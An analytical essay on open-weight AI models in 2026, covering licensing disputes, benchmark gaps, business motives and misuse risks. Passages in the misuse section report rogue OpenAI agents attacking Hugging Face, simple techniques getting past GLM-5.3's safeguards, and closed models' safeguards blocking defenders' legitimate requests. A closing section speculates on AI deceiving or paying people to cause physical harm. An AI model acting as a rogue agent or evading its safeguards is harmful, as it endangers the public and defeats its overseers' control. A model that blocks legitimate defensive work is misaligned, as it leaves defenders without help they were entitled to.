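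By June he had adopted the stricter reading. His sample then had 68 models, of which 28 were closed. Of the other 40, half had restricted licences and half had OSI-approved ones, and he counted none as open source AI. IBM had published a detailed account of its training and DeepSeek had released part of its training code, but neither had released enough to qualify. He left out OLMo and Pythia, a similar model from the research group EleutherAI, because they could not compete with the models in his sample.

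Half of the downloadable AI models have restricted licences, so what O'Grady warned about in 2023 has happened in AI, though not in software. He was nonetheless pleased with the G7's labels. If hardly any model can qualify as open source AI, companies will have to say "open weights", and "open source" can go back to describing code. Two years earlier he had thought that the market could not cope with levels and fine distinctions. He now admitted that a sliding scale might not catch on, but saw no alternative after two years without a consensus.

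The G7's labels also conflict with the terms he used in May. His "fully open" models are the G7's "Open Weights", and his "open weight" models are the G7's "Weights Available". In September he returned to the common meaning of "open weights" and applied it to Moonshot's Kimi K2, noting that the model was not open source despite a licence with "MIT" in its name. His changing usage creates a little of the confusion he wants others to avoid, because readers of the three articles have to check which meaning he intends.

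### Copyright and the OpenMDW licence

All these labels assume that a licence on weights has legal force, which is not settled. Copyright forbids others to copy a program, and an open source licence is the copyright owner's permission to copy it on certain conditions. If nobody owns a copyright in weights, which are numbers produced by training, nobody needs that permission, and the conditions do not bind a person who ignores them. O'Grady raised this in RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, published on 3 September 2026, and noted that open source licences could not be used for weights in that case. Meta's restrictions would also lose their basis in copyright, and Meta would have to rely on a contract, which binds the people who accepted it but not necessarily someone who got a copy from them.

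The Linux Foundation, which hosts many large open source projects, has written a licence for this situation, the Open Model, Data and Weights licence (OpenMDW). It is permissive and covers whatever parts of a model a developer chooses to release. By the end of August 2026, 12 publishers had released 48 groups of models under it, according to OpenMDW (2026). O'Grady's own list included 19 models from the chipmaker NVIDIA. On 13 August, Dolan submitted version 1.1 to the OSI on the foundation's behalf in *For Approval* (2026).

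The reviewers argued at length, and the Open Source Initiative's *August 2026 Archives by thread* (2026) includes a reminder to participants about the volume of their messages. Much of the dispute concerned a clause that ends a user's rights if the user starts certain lawsuits. Open source licences often have such a clause for patent suits, but this one also covers copyright. Dolan cited an older, OSI-approved licence with a comparable clause. The lawyer Pamela Chestek argued that if a developer includes a package under the MIT licence in a model release, OpenMDW's terms would also apply to that package, although its author never agreed to them.

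The reviewers also discussed which standard to apply. In a message that Dolan quoted, Richard Fontana of Red Hat opposed any looser test for an "AI license", because people could also use OpenMDW for ordinary software. McCoy Smith, another lawyer, replied that the OSI judges AI licences by both the original definition and the OSAID, and is no more lenient with them (quoted in Fontana 2026). Another reviewer conceded that nobody yet knows what law protects models but did not think this a reason to reject the licence, which worried John Colagioia.

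The OSI had not decided whether to approve the licence when O'Grady wrote in September, and he thought the objections might prevent approval. The decision would affect his own categories. A model under OpenMDW has no OSI-approved licence, so it isn't fully open by his May definition, but it also lacks the kind of restriction that made Llama "open weight" in his sense. If the OSI approved the licence, NVIDIA's 19 models would become fully open without NVIDIA releasing any more files.

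## How open models compare with closed ones, and what risks they carry

A downloadable model is of little use, however permissive its licence, if a closed one, available only through its maker's or its partners' services, does the job much better. In his May 2026 study, *Open and Closed: The Pursuit of Frontier Models*, O'Grady tried to measure how far behind the downloadable models were. An AI executive had compared them to a "pack of wolves" chasing the leaders. O'Grady assumed the chase would continue and asked how quickly the downloadable models were catching up.

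O'Grady had little faith in benchmarks, because database vendors had gamed one almost into irrelevance decades ago. But he knew no other way to compare dozens of models, so he chose six tests with published scores for many models and enough history to show a trend. The easiest, GSM8K, consists of primary-school arithmetic. HumanEval contains short programming problems, MMLU has about 14,000 questions on many subjects, and MATH covers competition mathematics. The two hardest are GPQA Diamond, on graduate-level science, and SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to fix 500 real bugs that users reported on GitHub.

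O'Grady gave five warnings about these scores. Models may have seen the questions in training. Their developers usually report their own results and run the tests in different ways. Each test covers a narrow kind of work, and all of them use only text. He also had to leave out newer and harder tests because they had too little history. This last limit probably matters most, because most models pass a test by the time it has years of scores. The gap between open and closed models on that test is then close to zero, even if they differ on other tasks.

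He then counted the months an open model needed to match a leading closed one:

| Test | Closed model | Open model that matched it | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | GPT-4 | Qwen | 18 |
| HumanEval | GPT-4 | Llama | 13 |
| MATH | GPT-4 | Llama | 13 |
| HumanEval | GPT-4o | Llama | 2 |
| GPQA Diamond | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek | 3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Opus 4.6 | MiniMax | 1 |

On the older tests, open models always matched GPT-4o within seven months. The research firm SemiAnalysis, using a composite of several tests, also found that DeepSeek V3 had almost matched GPT-4o by December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o came out. O'Grady concluded that there are "no clear capability moats" and that open models seem to be catching up faster.

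### Is the gap closing?

The one-month figure is the weakest in the table. OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified three months before O'Grady published it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws, such as tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that every model it probed, including one each from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. O'Grady had warned about contamination in general, but he did not mention the audit, and he cited the test again in September.

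The best score had also risen by only six points in the six months before the audit, from 74.9% to 80.9%, which made it easy for open models to catch up. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 then scored about 88%, when the best open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was at 81%. Something similar had happened on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek R1 beat every other model, open or closed, when it came out, but Google's Gemini took a large lead a few months later, and open models needed almost a year to close it. The lag therefore depends partly on how much the leading closed model has just improved.

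Contamination makes open models look closer to closed ones only if it helps open models more, and there is some evidence that it does. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzed 17 benchmarks, estimated that open models trail by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Contamination may not explain the whole difference, because private tests may also be harder or cover different skills.

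Other measurements also show a short gap, but not one that is shrinking steadily. According to *Open-weight models* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the average lag was about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and checked when a publicly available closed model had first reached each open model's score. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when its weights came out in 2024, DeepSeek R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3 was 95. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026, but Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind on 1 December.

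Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) gives O'Grady's side some support. Mozilla estimated that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would catch up in less than a year. However, Mozilla campaigns for open AI, and a small change in either rate would alter the date a great deal.

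The lag looks longer in cybersecurity. By 3 December, the best open model overall, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind on Raschka's measure. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* had found that the best open model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind closed models. The two figures are compatible, since they come from different tests and models, and a model's abilities can vary a good deal from its general score. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured a lag of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the earlier GLM-5.2 was closer to the leaders in cybersecurity than in general ability. In its tests, GLM-5.2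 was roughly level with a February 2026 model in cybersecurity and with a December 2025 model overall.

These figures support O'Grady if he means that no single ability stays exclusive for long, but not if he means that closed developers have no lasting advantage, because a company that is always three months ahead always has the best product. Raschka adds that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true lead could be longer. Open models may also be close because their developers use distillation, training them on closed models' answers. American companies accuse Chinese ones of distilling their models without permission. O'Grady calls the accusations unsubstantiated but accepts that, if true, distillation may explain part of the progress. In that case, developers of open models could follow quickly but still find it hard to lead.

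### When an open model is good enough

In RedMonk's September article *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, O'Grady argued that whether open models match closed ones matters less than whether they are good enough. He set that threshold at the closed models of November 2025, above all Anthropic's Opus, which had made AI far more useful. Open models had passed it about a month before he wrote, or in April on a looser definition of "good enough". Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was behind the best closed models but comparable to Opus 4.8 at roughly half the cost.

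He admitted that closed models still had an objective lead. K3 came tenth on one index of practical tasks, and open models had problems with speed and made-up answers. But he thought the difference was unimportant for many jobs. An investor quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) expected open models to eventually handle 95% of companies' queries. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, compared using the best models for everyday work to "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods".

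This is a better argument than the one about moats, because a company that wants its invoices sorted doesn't need a model that can do research. Its weakness is that it fixes the threshold at November 2025, while customers' expectations keep changing. In mid-2025 many developers would have called their coding tools good enough. A few months later they wanted Opus, a jump O'Grady had not foreseen. The Interconnects newsletter article *What comes next with open models* predicted in March 2026 that closed models would leap ahead in directions open ones were unlikely to follow. That had not happened by the summer, when Interconnects judged that Kimi K3 had brought open models closer to the leaders than at any time since DeepSeek R1. If it happens later, the threshold will move again.

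### Who gives models away, and why

In September, 51% of the 96 models RedMonk was tracking were open in some way. In O'Grady's May sample, 64% of the 42 American models were closed, while all 17 Chinese ones were downloadable. The Chinese open models tend to be larger, and their developers usually release the weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model. American developers often take a hundred days or more, if they release the weights at all. Meta published Llama 2's weights on the day it announced the model but never published those of Behemoth, a later and larger model. O'Grady thinks developers once delayed releasing weights mostly for safety reviews and now delay mostly for commercial reasons.

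O'Grady cites a report that Chinese open models' share of business use on OpenRouter rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the summer of 2026. OpenRouter passes requests to many different models. Its customers have chosen a service built for switching models, so the share among companies in general is probably much lower.

Training a model is expensive, but open models are free to download. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon Web Services, said at a conference in 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." O'Grady's explanation for why other companies do is that open weights, like open source before them, are "a tactic, not a business model". IBM, a RedMonk client, gives away its Granite models and sells consulting and software to the companies that use them. NVIDIA wants to sell chips, and Alibaba wants customers for its cloud. Google and Meta can pay for models with advertising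 revenue. China's government supports the country's developers in ways that include an $8 billion national fund.

The explanation has held up well since. Amazon released Ergo's weights about a year after Garman's remark, and it makes money when customers rent its computers to run a model, whoever built it. Start-ups such as Moonshot and DeepSeek have no such business. If they charge for running their own models, a cloud provider can offer the same weights for less, the problem that led MongoDB and Redis to change their licences. Anyone who relies on free models therefore depends on a company that may lose its reasons for giving them away. If it stops releasing them, the copies already downloaded will still work but will fall behind newer models.

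### Misuse, and what a closed model prevents

O'Grady doubts that AI companies keep their models closed only for safety. In 2019 OpenAI held back GPT-2, citing fears of spam and offensive text, and released the weights nine months later. He argues that as the commercial prospects improved, keeping a model closed became a way to create scarcity. He sees a commercial incentive at Anthropic too, though he accepts that the company sincerely believes in the dangers it describes.

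O'Grady thinks the fears about biological and nuclear weapons "may be somewhat overstated", because building such a weapon involves large practical barriers that attacking software does not. Materials, equipment and laboratory skill are hard to get, but a model that explains a procedure or finds a mistake reduces the skill needed, and for biology the other barriers may not be high enough. O'Grady gives no evidence on how much the models help. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology or offensive cyber tasks that testers set it. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. Neither result shows that the answers would have enabled anyone to build a weapon.

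O'Grady worries more about malware. He writes that AI would pose a clear risk even if all it did was cut the cost of malicious software to zero. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could already produce working attacks on versions of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each.

He weighs this against the value of open models to defenders. When rogue OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, Hugging Face sought help from leading closed models. Their safeguards blocked the requests, since a request to analyse an attack can look much like a request to carry one out, so Hugging Face used the open model GLM instead. The case shows that safeguards can hinder defenders. The developer of a closed model can reduce this problem by loosening restrictions for known defenders, but the developer of an open model has no way to tighten them for attackers.

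Anthropic tried something similar with Claude Mythos Preview, the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. The company gave it only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 offered similar abilities to anyone. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this result, though Fasano and colleagues also acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders.

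O'Grady replies that none of this may matter, because people can always get hold of software. Open models, he writes, are "not a genie that can be put back in a bottle". *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, published in June by the security newsletter Risky Business, used the same image. Nobody can recall weights once people have copied them, which is a reason to be careful before releasing a model. It doesn't show that Anthropic's delay was useless, because five months is enough to repair a lot of software, provided that its makers act on what the defenders find and users install the updates. Size also slows the spread a little. Kimi K3 is far too large for a home computer, although Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware catch up with the leaders within a year.

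Attackers' behaviour since September supports part of each position. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks and said attackers were combining widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Open models are therefore part of a practical problem, and O'Grady was too quick to wonder whether "academic or theoretical concerns" about them were relevant. But the resellers supply access to models without the owner's permission, so keeping a model closed does not fully protect it either. The agency added that the attackers were not exploiting any new weaknesses, so ordinary security work still helps.

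Developers could also leave material on cyberattacks out of the training data before they release a model's weights, which O'Grady did not discuss in September. Every copy of the model would then lack that knowledge, and users could not get around the gap by rewording their prompts, as they can with a refusal. Someone with enough skill and data could still train the knowledge back in, and leaving it out might make the model less useful to defenders.

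O'Grady's belief that software will get out also makes him sceptical of bans. In late July 2026, less than a week after Kimi K3 came out, senior US officials floated a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models, along with sanctions. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter against restricting open models, and 235 companies, including Google and OpenAI, had signed it by the end of the week. Mozilla wrote in September that the US government had debated a ban and decided against it. Such a ban would have restricted law-abiding companies but done little to stop criminals. O'Grady's objection is weaker against rules that apply before release, such as a duty to test a model for dangerous abilities, because the developer still has the only copy then.

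### The chance that AI wipes out humanity

An October 2026 episode of Brandon Whichard's podcast, The Enterprise AI Show, ended with a question about human extinction. According to the show's notes, O'Grady "takes the under on a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity", meaning he thinks the chance is lower than 10%. The notes don't give his own estimate. His reason was that the industry does not distinguish clearly enough between what AI can do digitally and what it can do physically.

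He had made the same point about biological weapons. It is a fair correction to forecasts in which a high score on a programming test counts as a step towards killing everyone. An AI system would need materials, machines and time to kill everyone, and people would have many chances to notice and stop it.

But software can have physical effects without a body. It can pay, deceive or persuade people, and someone who receives instructions and money by email may not know who sent them. Software also already controls factories, power networks and robots, and an attacker who gains access to those controls can do physical damage from a distance. The gap O'Grady describes is real, but it narrows whenever a company lets an agent spend money or operate equipment, and he expects the agent business to grow faster than any other part of the market. His answer would be more reassuring if he had said how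 far below 10% he puts the chance of extinction, since even 1% would be an enormous risk.

### Company valuations and the bubble

O'Grady is more confident about a financial collapse. When he wrote in September, Anthropic and OpenAI were each aiming for a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. He argued that to justify those valuations, they would have to hold off cheaper rivals and keep growing at an extraordinary rate while raising prices enough to make a profit, since they were still subsidising customers' use. On The Enterprise AI Show, he also questioned circular investments, such as a chipmaker investing in an AI company that spends the money on the chipmaker's products. Such deals make demand look stronger than it is.

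Open models limit what closed developers can charge. If a free model does most jobs nearly as well, customers will pay extra only for the hardest ones. Closed developers' valuations could still be justified if those jobs are worth enough, and a model that is a few months ahead may be valuable to a bank or a drug company. O'Grady did not estimate how much such customers would pay.

In February, O'Grady had already written in *Besieged* that "Objectively the industry is in a bubble, and bubbles have only one fate." He pointed to huge spending on data centres, impatient investors and the large share of the stock market that depended on AI, and he compared the arithmetic of some deals to three-card monte, a street swindle. These are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but "objectively" is too strong for an argument that includes no estimate of what the companies are worth. He doesn't think a crash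 would make the technology go away, and in the same article he compared AI to the internet, which outlived its own bubble. Investors have changed their minds about open models before. They took 33 days to react to the strong model DeepSeek released at Christmas 2024, then cut NVIDIA's market value by more than half a trillion dollars, though the fall proved temporary.
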